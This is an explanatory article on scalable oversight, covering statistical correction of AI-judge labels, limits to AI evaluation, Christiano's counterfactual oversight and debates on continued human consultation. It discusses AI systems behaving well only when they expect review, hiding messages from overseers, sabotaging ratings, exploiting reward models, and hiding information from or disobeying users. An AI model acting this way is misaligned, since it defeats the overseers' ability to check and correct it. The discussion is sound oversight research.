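Return to the judge that approves 86% of answers when people would approve 80%. Suppose it wrongly approves 8% of all answers and wrongly rejects 2%, and that humans check 500 of 10,000. If the checked cases are typical, the three possible estimates are:

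- AI labels alone: 86%, give or take 0.7 points
- human labels alone: 80%, give or take 3.5 points
- both, with the correction: 80%, give or take 2.8 points

The AI-only interval is the narrowest and excludes the right answer. The corrected interval is a modest improvement on human labels alone.

This formula uses the variance of the judge's errors, whereas Christiano's uses the average of their squares, because here the number of human checks is fixed in advance. A judge that always scored exactly 0.1 too high would do no harm, since a few checks would reveal the error and the software could subtract it from every score.

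The method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but its basic form requires the checked and unchecked cases to come from the same population. If humans check only answers that users have complained about, the bias they measure in the judge won't apply to the rest. The judge also must not have learned from the human labels used to correct it.

A later refinement multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ, which reduces their influence if they predict human scores poorly. With the best λ, adding a judge never makes the estimate less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this version to compare translation systems and shows that, when AI scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI scores. The paper calculates ρ from the differences between two systems' scores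 on the same sentence. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the labels, and 0.9 saves about 81%. A negative correlation also helps, since λ can be negative.

Gao and colleagues tested the approach by repeatedly drawing samples from six translation datasets. Each sample had 20 to 200 sentences scored by humans and 800 scored only by software. The 95% intervals from one AI judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were consistently narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

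With very few human scores, the standard significance test can produce too many false positives, partly because the software has to estimate λ and the variances from the same small sample. Gao and colleagues offer a test that is more reliable in this situation but less likely to detect real differences. They also found that, with or without AI, fewer human scores are needed when people score both systems on the same sentences. Using different sentences for each system raises the variance of the corrected estimate by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

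### When the judge is no better than the model

Developers most want help with judging a new model that may be better than every available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is where AI labels save least. They consider yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer is correct. An unlimited supply of AI verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

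1/(1 − ρ²)

No unbiased method that uses the same randomly sampled verdicts can do better. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the new model's answers, ρ² can't exceed one half. The multiplier is then at most 2, so AI labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose the model's answers and the judge's verdicts are each right 80% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects every wrong answer, but it also rejects right answers that make up 20% of the total, so half of its rejections are mistaken. ρ² is then 0.375 and the multiplier is 1.6, so 500 human labels with the judge are equivalent to at most 800 without it. The judges in the earlier table that disagreed with humans 10% or 1% of the time could save more labels because they made fewer errors than the assistant they judged, which humans rejected 20% of the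 time. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the multiplier rises from 2 to 4.

A high rate of agreement with humans doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. Graded against the judge's answers, X scores 95 and Y scores 85, because a model is marked wrong whenever it gets a question right that the judge got wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge will reverse the order of any set of models that improve on it in this way. More generally, a judge that agrees with humans 90% of the time is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

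In experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on experts' comparisons of chatbot answers, the multiplier was below 2, and often well below, in every case but one, in which leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but not enough to raise the multiplier above 2 for models close to the judge's level.

The judges in these experiments are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models developers use. It assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier, as with checking whether an essay stays under 500 words compared with writing a good one, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. The limit also applies to cheap human labels. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they rate, their labels can at most double the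 value of labels from experts.

### Correcting the labels used for training

So far the aim has been to measure how good a system is. Xia and colleagues apply the correction to training. Their first method modifies direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains an assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO gives each comparison a loss, a penalty that is small when the assistant already favours the answer labelled as better. The corrected version minimises

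(average loss with AI labels) − (average of w × [loss with AI label − loss with human label])

The second average covers only the comparisons that humans have labelled. The weight w is needed because those comparisons may come from an older dataset, with answers written by a different system. If the system that wrote the AI-labelled answers is twice as likely as the older system to write each answer in a pair, w is 2 × 2 = 4.

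Their guarantee for this method rests on four assumptions:

- The Bradley-Terry formula describes human preferences, and the assistant can represent the reward behind them.
- The two systems' answers overlap enough to keep w within bounds.
- The set of possible assistants has limited complexity, measured by a number v.
- The judge disagrees with humans at a rate ν, which is small if the two are well aligned.

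The trained assistant then falls short of the best possible one by an amount at most proportional to

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in estimating w)

Here N is the number of AI labels and n the number of human ones. The middle term depends on n and ν only through the ratio ν/n. If a better judge cuts disagreement from 10% to 1%, that term stays the same size with a tenth as many human labels. Christiano's formula has the same implication, but the bound's constant of proportionality is unknown, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many labels to buy.

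Their second method directly estimates, without relying on Bradley-Terry, how often people would prefer the assistant's answers to those of the model it started from. Its guarantee depends partly on the product of the errors in w and in the judge's estimated preference probabilities, so accuracy in either limits the damage from errors in the other.

The table shows the first method's results as the percentage of contests in which the trained model's output beat a comparison text. In every test, the "human" labels either covered 20% of the comparisons or stood in for those of a better annotator.

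| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All labels correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 77% |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 90% |
| Chat | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 92% |
| Chat, with a weak AI judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 60% |

The first three tests are less realistic than the last. In those three, Xia and colleagues created the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the correct labels at random, then restored the correct ones for a fifth of the comparisons. Random flips make preferences look weaker, but they don't push the assistant consistently towards longer answers, for example. The last test used a small language model as the judge and a larger one in place of humans, and the two agreed on 62% of comparisons. The correction still helped, but it closed less of the gap than in the other tests.

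The second method did worse in a similar test on summaries, where it closed only 21% of the gap. A variant that gave extra weight to the better labels closed 71%, which suggests that the AI labels still had too much influence.

None of these comparisons includes a model trained only on the smaller set of better labels, so they don't show how many human labels the AI labels saved. They do show that correcting AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected.

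### Sending the right cases to people

The correction can use human time better if people check more of the cases where the judge is least reliable. Suppose the judge disagrees with humans on 4% of easy cases and 34% of hard ones, and a fifth of cases are hard, so it disagrees on 10% overall, as in the earlier example. Checking 5% of each kind gives a variance of 2.06/N. If people instead check 10.7% of hard cases and 3.6% of easy ones, they do the same amount of work and the variance falls to 1.59/N. The estimate remains unbiased because the software divides each correction by the rate at which people check that kind of case.

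Routing systems usually divide the work between humans and AI more firmly. The router in *Hybrid Preferences*, for instance, sends some comparisons to humans and the rest to an AI judge. This avoids paying people for labels that the judge would have got right. But if nobody checks the judge's labels, any bias in them remains. In the example, if all the judge's errors on easy cases were wrongful approvals, leaving those cases to the judge would make the overall approval rate 3.2 points too high, even with perfect human labels on every hard case.

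Ding and colleagues used their human labels to correct the AI labels on the remaining comparisons, following prediction-powered inference. The model trained with this correction was about as accurate on average as the one trained without it, but more accurate for the people it served worst. This fits the idea that a judge can be biased about particular people even when it is nearly unbiased for the whole population. The people in this test, as in all their training experiments, were invented profiles.

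### What developers still buy human labels for

Skywork AI used a small set of trusted human labels as the core of a much larger dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that people verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, while software curated tens of millions more. People verified only a couple of percent of the final training pool. Even at 70 cents each, 500,000 human labels would cost $350,000. Tens of millions would cost many times that, and the project had fewer than 20 annotators, too few to produce that many.

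Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the initial human-labelled set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated ones helped steadily. Skywork credits human effort with most of the gains, yet the largest gains came in the automatic stage. Both can be true if the software relied on the human labels to choose which comparisons to keep, but the results don't separate the two contributions. They also come from one company's reward models, and laboratories with larger budgets or different products may divide the work between people and software differently.

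Developers and their customers also need people to judge specialised work that has no answer key. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on decisions that European executives face, concludes that human experts are the best judges of such open-ended tasks. Its comparison with AI is limited because it tested only one AI judge. It also notes that expert judgments are hard to keep up to date, because a different group of experts would give somewhat different scores. Once the original experts are unavailable, adding a newer model may mean repeating the whole study.

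An AI judge can score the newer model immediately, but fresh human labels are still needed because, as Dorner and colleagues point out, a judge's bias can vary widely from one model to another. A correction measured on last year's model may be wrong for this year's, especially if the new model's answers are longer or its mistakes are harder to spot.

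## Could a system predict a person's verdict instead of asking for it?

Checking a random sample of an AI judge's scores can show how good an assistant is on average. Christiano proposed using the same kind of sampling to control what a system does while it works. Suppose a program trades assets for a pension fund. Having a person approve every trade would limit the program to her reading speed. But without her approval, a rule such as "buy anything whose price should be higher tomorrow" may lead it to buy an asset that a court is about to freeze, or one that the fund's members would be ashamed to own. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, on Arbital, describes an alternative in which the program predicts what a person would say about each trade and acts on that prediction, but very rarely asks her. This is called counterfactual oversight because the consultation usually doesn't happen.

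### A coin for every decision

The procedure for each decision is as follows:

1. The system flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
2. On heads, it sends the case and the relevant background to a person, who may answer long after the decision. On tails, nobody looks at the case.
3. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin had come up heads, and acts on the prediction.
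4. When a real verdict arrives, the system learns from it.

The person therefore doesn't authorise even the decisions she reviews. A trade may have gone through by the time she objects to it, in which case her verdict helps only with later trades.

Because the verdict isn't needed immediately, each review can be very thorough. The table compares three ways of overseeing a million decisions a day, assuming reviewers work eight-hour days.

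| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed | Hours of human work a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person spends a minute on every decision | 1,000,000 | 16,667 | 2,083 |
| One person spends five hours on each sampled decision | 10 | 50 | 6 or 7 |
| Twelve people spend five hours on each sampled decision | 10 | 600 | 75 |

A sampled decision gets 300 times as much thought as it would in a one-minute review, for 0.3% of the total work. A panel of twelve still needs less than 4%. Christiano even imagines a "democracy-in-the-loop", though he expects some practical problems. The system then has to match a careful judgment, or a whole group's judgment, although most of its decisions take no human time.

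Developers can test the predictions against the cases that Anna actually reviews, where the question "What would Anna say after five hours with this file?" has a definite answer. A very good predictor might not need any reviews, because it could work out what Anna would say if someone had trained her for the job. But Christiano conservatively assumes that the predictions will be good only if somebody actually sets up the consultation.

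The system must not be able to guess which cases people will review. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, Christiano selects cases for review at random after the system has made its decision. If the system can't predict the selection, it can't limit its good behavior to the reviewed cases, so its record on those cases is fair evidence about the rest. The reviewer also needs to reach her verdict independently of the system's prediction. A forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that the prediction can otherwise help make itself true. If Anna sees a prediction that she will probably approve, she may approve for that reason.

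### Why not stop asking altogether?

One of Christiano's two reasons for keeping some consultation is that the overseer needs to stay in practice, since someone who reviews one case in a century will forget what she is supposed to do. Regular practice is easy to arrange, because one person can oversee thousands of machines in a warehouse and still review a few decisions every day or month.

The other reason is training data, and the amount needed depends on how capable the system is. A capable system can learn a lot about its overseer without seeing her verdicts. If it hears her say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can infer that she would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weak system may need regular verdicts on real cases, but similar systems can share them. If 10,000 delivery robots share 100 verdicts a day, that averages one verdict per robot every 100 days.

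Christiano says a weak predictor may miss things a person would catch, but won't fail because its preferences differ from that person's. In practice, the two kinds of failure may be hard to tell apart. A trading program that wrongly predicts that Anna doesn't mind risk will trade just like one whose own objective ignores risk. The advantage of the predicting program is that Anna's later verdicts can correct it.

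### When approval is as good as the real thing

Christiano also argues that this kind of oversight might involve no loss of performance. In *AI control on the cheap*, on Arbital, he compares a system that seeks approval with an imaginary one that directly pursues what people value. Let A(a) be the approval that action a would receive, and V(a) its value to us once we count all its effects. The two systems make the same choices if

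𝔼[A(a) | e] = 𝔼[V(a) | e]

for every action a and any evidence e that the system has. In other words, given everything the system knows, the approval it expects for each action has to equal the value it expects the action to have.

The overseers can still make mistakes, as long as the system can't predict them. If their scores are sometimes 0.2 too high and equally often 0.2 too low, with no pattern that the system could detect, the errors cancel out in its expectations. But suppose they give an extra 0.1 to any proposal with an attractive chart, and the system has learned this. Plan X has no chart and is worth 0.70. Plan Y has a chart and is worth 0.65, so its expected approval is 0.75. The system picks Y and the fund loses 0.05. (If the overseers scored every plan 0.1 too high, the choice would still be right, so the condition is slightly stricter than necessary.)

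A more capable system can detect more of these patterns, so the condition gets harder to meet as systems improve, unless oversight improves too. Christiano thinks it can, since overseers might spend several hours on a decision the system made in a minute, ask AI assistants as powerful as the system hundreds of questions, and inspect the system's internal state. He calls it "quite plausible" that approval would then reflect everything the system can work out about an action's value, but he admits that this isn't obvious and that the whole argument is informal.

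Extra effort doesn't always help, because checking some things is harder than doing them. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the example of a program that has to draw a cat without hiding a secret message in the picture. An overseer who can't detect such messages has to give every picture the same score, even if she is smarter than the program. Because the program has information about whether it hid a message and she doesn't, a picture's expected approval can differ from its expected value. In another example, a program solves a Sudoku but submits only part of its solution, and the overseer can't tell whether that part belongs to a valid solution. This case is easier to fix, since the program can show her the rest. A program that drew a cat with no hidden message has no similarly short way to prove it.

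### What the oversight would cost

Christiano's goal is "additive overhead", an oversight cost that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the system. Suppose teaching a system what people would approve of costs $1 million. That adds 10% to the cost of a $10 million system but only 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion one. If oversight instead cost a fixed 10% of the total, overseeing the larger system would cost $100 million.

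He is optimistic because the system needs human verdicts only to learn what people want, not to learn how to do the job. A trading program, for example, can learn how markets behave from years of prices that nobody has to label. The long reviews also supply training data without delaying the system's decisions.

Reviewing a fixed share of decisions at random doesn't by itself make the overhead additive, because ten times as many decisions would need ten times as many reviews. The share that people review has to fall as the system takes on more work. Christiano's correction formula allows it to fall as predictions improve, but nobody knows whether it could fall fast enough. He would accept less than the ideal, since he suspects that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or even twice as much. He still prefers to aim for no overhead, because designs that seem only slightly inefficient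 may turn out to be completely impractical.

### Rare disasters

In the Future of Life Institute's grant summary *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), Christiano names two difficulties with his proposal: the system may predict the operator wrongly, and people may be unable to judge complex work without help. Wrong predictions are harder to catch when people review only a small share of decisions. If reviewers check ten decisions a day and reject none for a month, those 300 reviews show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. For a system that makes a million decisions a day, that could still mean 10,000 mistakes a day. Showing that the error rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 reviews without a rejection, or 82 years at the same pace.

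Learning from mistakes is just as slow. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, which Christiano wrote by early 2016, considers a system whose overseers review 1% of its decisions. On average, the system will make 99 bad decisions of the same kind before they review one. If they review only 0.001%, it will make 99,999. At that lower rate, if the dangerous situation arises once a day, the average wait for a review is about 274 years.

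Christiano says this delay is probably the biggest reason to consult people at a significant rate. It also qualifies his claim that strong systems need little consultation. Such systems may need few examples to learn what people want, but people still have to check often enough to catch errors that happen at the worst possible moment. If a single error would be disastrous, a verdict that arrives afterwards is too late, however often people check.

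He replies that people shouldn't rely on random sampling alone. Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* sketches a program that invents realistic cases the system is likely to get wrong, so that an overseer can judge them in advance. The trading program might face an invented market crash or a forged court order before it meets a real one. *Learning with catastrophes*, on the Alignment Forum, assumes that someone can recognise a catastrophe when it occurs in training, and calls designing practical algorithms for this setting an open problem.

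Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that such a search can miss dangerous inputs that users later come across by chance or find with greater resources. An intelligent system may also behave well when it suspects that it is in training. Invented cases therefore bring back the problem that unpredictable sampling was supposed to solve, because a system may be able to tell them from real ones. They seem a useful addition to random reviews but a poor replacement for them.

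### Unfamiliar situations and shared mistakes

Most training data comes from the past, and the world changes. Christiano answers that random reviews draw on the decisions the system is making now, so new situations enter the training data as they arise. A system that keeps track of time could also learn to anticipate trends. But at ten reviews a day, if a new kind of trade makes up 1% of decisions, the first review of one comes after about ten days. By then the program has made 100,000 of these trades.

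Christiano acknowledges that responding quickly to change requires frequent oversight, and that the method has problems if the overseer is no longer available. One of his suggestions is a second program that compares each new case with the training data and stops the system when it is more than 99% confident that the case is different. Deciding which differences matter is difficult. He points out that a simple version would reject anything with a calendar in it, because the current date never appears in the earlier data. He proposes more elaborate versions but describes the scheme as "not very good", and offers it mainly as evidence that the problem isn't impossible.

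Models can make large errors in predicting people's moral judgments when the wording is unfamiliar. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models matched people's ratings of 30 moral scenarios close to those in their training data, but matched them less well when small wording changes altered the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models mostly rated the two campaigns as equally moral. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better on these items. But an overseer's verdict often depends on one word in a long file, so it is important to test for this weakness.

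Even a perfect predictor would repeat the overseer's mistakes. Christiano says that with a strong predictor, any failure is either a prediction error or one that would also have occurred with real human oversight. If the fund's reviewers all misunderstand a complicated contract, the program will repeat their mistake in every trade that involves one, whereas thousands of separate reviewers might have made different mistakes. Christiano's main protections against this are longer reviews and AI assistance. An imperfect predictor might do worse, and the post on counterfactual oracles raises the possibility that an approximate model of a person would behave like someone with non-human values.

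The coin also does not protect against a system that wants to avoid oversight. Christiano accepts that such a system would have many opportunities to cut people out, and says any successful approach must either make this impossible or ensure the system has no motive to do it. He thinks the predictor adds only slightly to the existing weak points, such as the communication channel and the person's understanding of the situation.

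### Who predicts careful judgment better?

Christiano proposed a direct test of whether the predictions are good enough. Researchers would record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate about it at length, and compare how well an AI and a human predict their conclusion. The obvious human to choose is the operator who would otherwise have decided on the spot, perhaps in a hurry or under emotional pressure. If the AI predicts better, Christiano says, the objection to automated decisions becomes "substantially weaker", because the operator's quick decision only approximates what she would conclude with more time.

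In a 2018 experiment, Evans and colleagues predicted careful answers from quick ones, but they didn't compare a model with a human predictor. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the whole test either, though several have tried parts of it.

Models predict ordinary opinions very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models had smaller errors than nearly all individual people on the same everyday scenarios. This study has the human comparison that Christiano wanted, but the answers were survey ratings rather than the results of long deliberation. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) explains why a model that predicts survey ratings well may not predict people's views after deliberation. A model can recall what Republicans typically believe, but to predict how a Republican will respond to balanced arguments, it has to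 work out how she would revise those beliefs.

The South Korean poll on two nuclear reactors tests this second ability. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after the final three-day session. Jang and colleagues ran their simulated panels on six models, and all six ended with a majority for halting construction. Their final shares for resuming ranged from 30.6% to 49.1%, so even the closest was 10 points too low. Predicting no change from the first survey would have been off by only 2.2 points.

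That simple forecast would often fail elsewhere, since *DeliberationBench* notes that deliberation commonly shifts average opinion substantially. The researchers also gave each simulated agent little information, only its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. When they added the respondent's first answers, the final shares rose to between 43% and 54%. Asking a model directly for the panel's conclusion might work better than simulating its members one by one. This poll can't show whether it does, because all six models had already learned the result, so a fair test needs a deliberation that hasn't happened yet.

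Simulated groups also agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) simulated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, using an AI agent for each member that started from that person's answer before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every human member spoke, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, while the simulated versions did so 85% of the time, or 96% with the model's reasoning mode on. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 74% of the simulated groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. A pension fund that used such a simulation in place of a committee could mistake a disputed trade for an uncontroversial one. Shao's main results come from one model and one puzzle, though, and a question about values might produce a different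 pattern.

Results on whether AI groups improve through discussion are mixed:

- In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three small models gave better estimates after deliberating, as human groups had in an earlier study. The tasks included counting disks in a picture and forecasting sports results.
- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) put one person and two AI judges in each group. The AI judges that started with a well-founded belief went from 84% to 99% accuracy after hearing a debate, then lost the gain in the discussion that followed. People's accuracy rose at every stage.
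- *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) cites a comparison of 54 models with 526 human responses collected after real deliberations. On an index of how well agreement about reasons matches agreement about conclusions, people averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18. The latest reasoning models did not do systematically better than the others.

These three results don't settle Christiano's question, because a model could deliberate poorly and still predict people's conclusions well. But they do suggest that having models act out a discussion is an unreliable way to predict those conclusions. The errors may also tend in one direction. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models overestimated how punitive people were towards those who break social norms and how ready people were to intervene. A system with that bias would sometimes act when its overseers would have preferred restraint.

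Medicine is a natural place to test this, because relatives already have to predict what unconscious patients would want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no more reliable than chance, while *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* says only that they are often inaccurate. An AI might not have to be very good to do better, but the article on futility says that research has not yet shown whether it does. It also reports that about 30% of patients change their own preferences in unpredictable ways, which limits how accurate any predictor can be.

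Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to models that predict a patient's wishes from her digital records. If the records show what she wanted, doctors can read them directly, with more context than the model would preserve. If they don't, the model can at best infer her wishes from what similar people want. The first objection is strong for a single patient but much weaker for a million trades a day, because nobody has time to read the records. The second applies to both. An unconscious patient also can't answer if she is randomly chosen to be asked, so doctors would have to test the predictor on patients who can answer and assume it works equally well for those who can't.

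## Will more capable systems still need direct human intervention?

Doctors predict what an unconscious patient would want because she can't tell them. Most people can answer, so developers of more capable systems will have to decide when a real answer is still worth the trouble. That depends on what the person is there to do. Suppose Priya is selling her flat and an AI assistant deals with the buyers. She might do any of three jobs:

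- Supply information. She tells the assistant that she would take a lower price for a quick sale.
- Check the assistant's model of her. She gives her verdict on a few sample offers, and someone compares it with what the assistant predicted.
- Authorise action. She signs the contract.

Better prediction mainly reduces how much Priya has to tell the assistant. If it can work out from her emails that she is in a hurry, she doesn't have to say so. But the assistant's confidence is poor evidence that it has understood her, so checking its predictions still requires some of her actual decisions. Even an assistant that predicts her correctly 99 times in 100 can't sign for her unless she has given it that power. Because the flat is hers, she may turn down a good offer for a reason she can't explain.

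In Christiano's counterfactual oversight, a person's review of a randomly chosen decision both supplies information and checks the system's prediction, but it doesn't authorise the decision.

### Where people still add accuracy

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to keep people involved as AI improves. People may still have some abilities that AI lacks, even in fields where AI is better overall. They are also the authority on what they want, and what they want changes. Finally, a very capable AI judge might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and societies have much more experience of guarding against sabotage by people than by machines.

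A team at Google DeepMind tested whether people could still help with a task at which AI was better overall. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini model. Skilled human raters had already supplied a reference answer for each sentence. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Raters recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the online raters were right 71.3% of the time.

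Using human verdicts on those 280 sentences and AI verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The gain is small because the sentences on which people were about 11 points more accurate made up only 15% of the total. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

If a newer model also did better than people on the hard sentences, human verdicts would no longer improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues accept that the balance will keep shifting, and add that there is little reason to keep people in most decisions if AI alone consistently outperforms teams of people and AI. That may be true where people only supply information, but it doesn't follow that they are no longer needed to authorise action. Priya still has the right to decide whether to sell her property, even if her assistant is a better judge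 of prices.

### The exchange with Charlie Steiner

An earlier forum post with the same title, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024), led to a debate about whether people's authority over their own values means that AI must keep consulting them. The post describes questions about human values as cases where people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. An expert can overrule a rater about the date of a battle, but it is much less clear what it would mean to overrule everybody about what people value. Bridgers and colleagues also doubt that AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

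Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the forum, disagreed with both claims. He pointed out that people give different answers in different contexts, and that turning their answers into good decisions can take a lot of interpretation. People also sometimes disagree with their own answers. For example, a woman might say that a hospital should treat the youngest patients first, then say that she doesn't trust her judgment on such questions and would rather rely on another procedure, perhaps even an AI. If everything she said about her values were accurate by definition, both statements would have to be accurate even though they contradict each other.

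Steiner also expects AI to become able to predict what people will do in new situations. He sees this as partly good news, because if someone found a philosophically satisfying way to turn moral questions into questions about how people would behave, accurate predictions would solve most of the remaining problem. But he thinks developers could no longer rely on an AI's ignorance about people to keep it open to correction, since a system that asks its owner for guidance only because it can't predict her would have no reason to ask once it could.

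In reply, Bridgers and colleagues accepted that people can be wrong about their values when they are rushed, badly informed or poorly motivated. They claimed that an action can't be in line with human values if no human would endorse it under the best conditions. They conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word for this and suggested saying that people are by definition the source of information about human values.

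They also described how people might supply that information. Carefully chosen and trained people would discuss a series of questions, and an AI would turn their answers into a draft constitution, a set of written principles for an AI to follow. The AI would work out what the draft implied in various scenarios, and the people would criticise it. The AI could object if their criticisms contradicted what they had said earlier. The group would keep revising the draft, and people would decide whether the result was reasonable.

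Steiner agreed that people are the source but thought trying to make them more accurate was the wrong plan. People are inconsistent even in settings that seem neutral, and some may see their snap judgments as an important part of being human rather than as errors to remove. Their conclusions also depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the arguments, so it is hard to call one answer more accurate than another. He proposed that AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to this inconsistency and disagreement.

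In an invented example of what robustness might involve, three committees with similar members consider two plans for a park, and each reads a different briefing.

| Plan | Approval after briefing 1 | After briefing 2 | After briefing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Concert stage | 95% | 90% | 10% | 65% |

A system that maximises average approval builds the stage, while one that avoids plans with very low approval under any briefing builds the playground. Steiner's approach needs some rule for combining these results. Choosing the rule is a value judgment, and even perfect predictions of all three committees wouldn't determine which rule to use.

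His most direct argument against the need for real consultation is that an AI could predict the committee that reviews the constitution, as it could any other physical system. Before an important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would say about its proposal and treat the prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, he says, the members don't have to meet. He adds that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only as a calculation inside the AI's decision-making.

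Bridgers and colleagues responded by asking how anyone would know that the AI had learned robust values and was predicting accurately. They argued that people would have to evaluate what it had learned, though perhaps not by rating one response at a time. They agreed that further human input could be more limited if the evaluation went well, but said some would still be necessary because values change and systems can drift. They were also reluctant to assume that AI knows best or to ignore people who disagree with it.

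By this point the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that people are the source of human values and that accurate prediction would reduce how much input people need to give. They disagree mainly about checking the predictions, and Bridgers and colleagues seem to be right about this. Steiner's argument depends on the predicted committee being accurate, and someone has to test that by comparing it with a real committee at least occasionally.

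But the definition doesn't imply that people must give frequent verdicts. Historians can learn a great deal from Abraham Lincoln's letters and speeches about what he valued, even though he was the source of those values and can't answer questions. And if the standard is what people would endorse under the best conditions, no actual committee works under those conditions, so its verdict is strong evidence about human values but can still be wrong.

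Neither side says much about authorisation. Bridgers and colleagues focus mainly on training, evaluating and monitoring systems rather than approving their decisions as they happen. Steiner treats the committee's verdict as feedback on a proposal. But if the committee's job is to consent on behalf of a town, a correct prediction that it would consent can't replace its actual consent.

### Searching for approval makes predictions less reliable

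Steiner's AI would use its predictions to choose among proposals, which is harder than predicting verdicts on a fixed list. Suppose a committee would score every proposal 0.5, and the AI's predictions are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The AI picks the proposal with the highest predicted score.

| Proposals considered | Average predicted score of the winner | Committee's real score |
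|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The winner is the proposal that the AI overestimates most. Reviewing the winner would reveal this problem, but reviewing proposals at random wouldn't, because the errors cancel out across all of them. Christiano's random reviews have the same advantage as reviewing the winner because they sample decisions that a system actually made.

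A better predictor doesn't necessarily solve this if the AI also considers more proposals. For example, halving the errors while increasing the number of proposals from 10 to a million raises the average overestimate from 0.15 to 0.24. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors wouldn't be independent or follow this exact distribution.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, point to early experiments with reward models in which a modest number of human labels was enough to train a program for a long time. But when people stopped supplying new labels, the program eventually found undesirable behaviours that the reward model scored highly. Tallinn and Ngo conclude that reward models will probably need people to keep evaluating AI behaviour as it expands into new areas. Today's reward models are much better, but developers also use them to train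 much stronger systems.

### Users as continual evaluators

Tallinn and Ngo doubt that developers alone can supply enough evaluations for systems that do many kinds of work. They propose that users evaluate the systems while using them, so that training continues after release. Users could report that an assistant contradicted itself, misunderstood them or acted without instructions. For example, a user can easily notice that her assistant emailed a buyer without being asked, even if she can't judge how the email will affect the sale.

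Users would need to evaluate only a small fraction of an assistant's actions. If a million people each gave an assistant 20 tasks a day and evaluated one in a thousand, the developer would receive 20,000 evaluations a day. These would cover the tasks people actually use the assistant for and quickly reflect new behaviour. Tallinn and Ngo think they would also be more informative than clicks or likes, which people give for many reasons. But users may comment mainly when something annoys them, so the developer would still have to ask randomly chosen users for evaluations.

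These evaluations supply information and check what the system has learned. For authorisation, Tallinn and Ngo suggest a principle of deference, under which developers should be wary of designing AI to take actions that its user has explicitly forbidden. The principle covers only prohibitions, so an assistant may still refuse a user's request to do something illegal or unethical.

They worry that a system that aims to serve its user's idealised preferences might decide that it understands her better than she does, then hide information from her or disobey her. They would instead build "delegates", which use their own judgment about how to carry out a task but have no goals outside it. If Priya asks for help selling her flat, the delegate shouldn't also sell her car, even if it correctly predicts that she would be pleased. Developers could penalise such actions in training to keep systems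 within their instructions.

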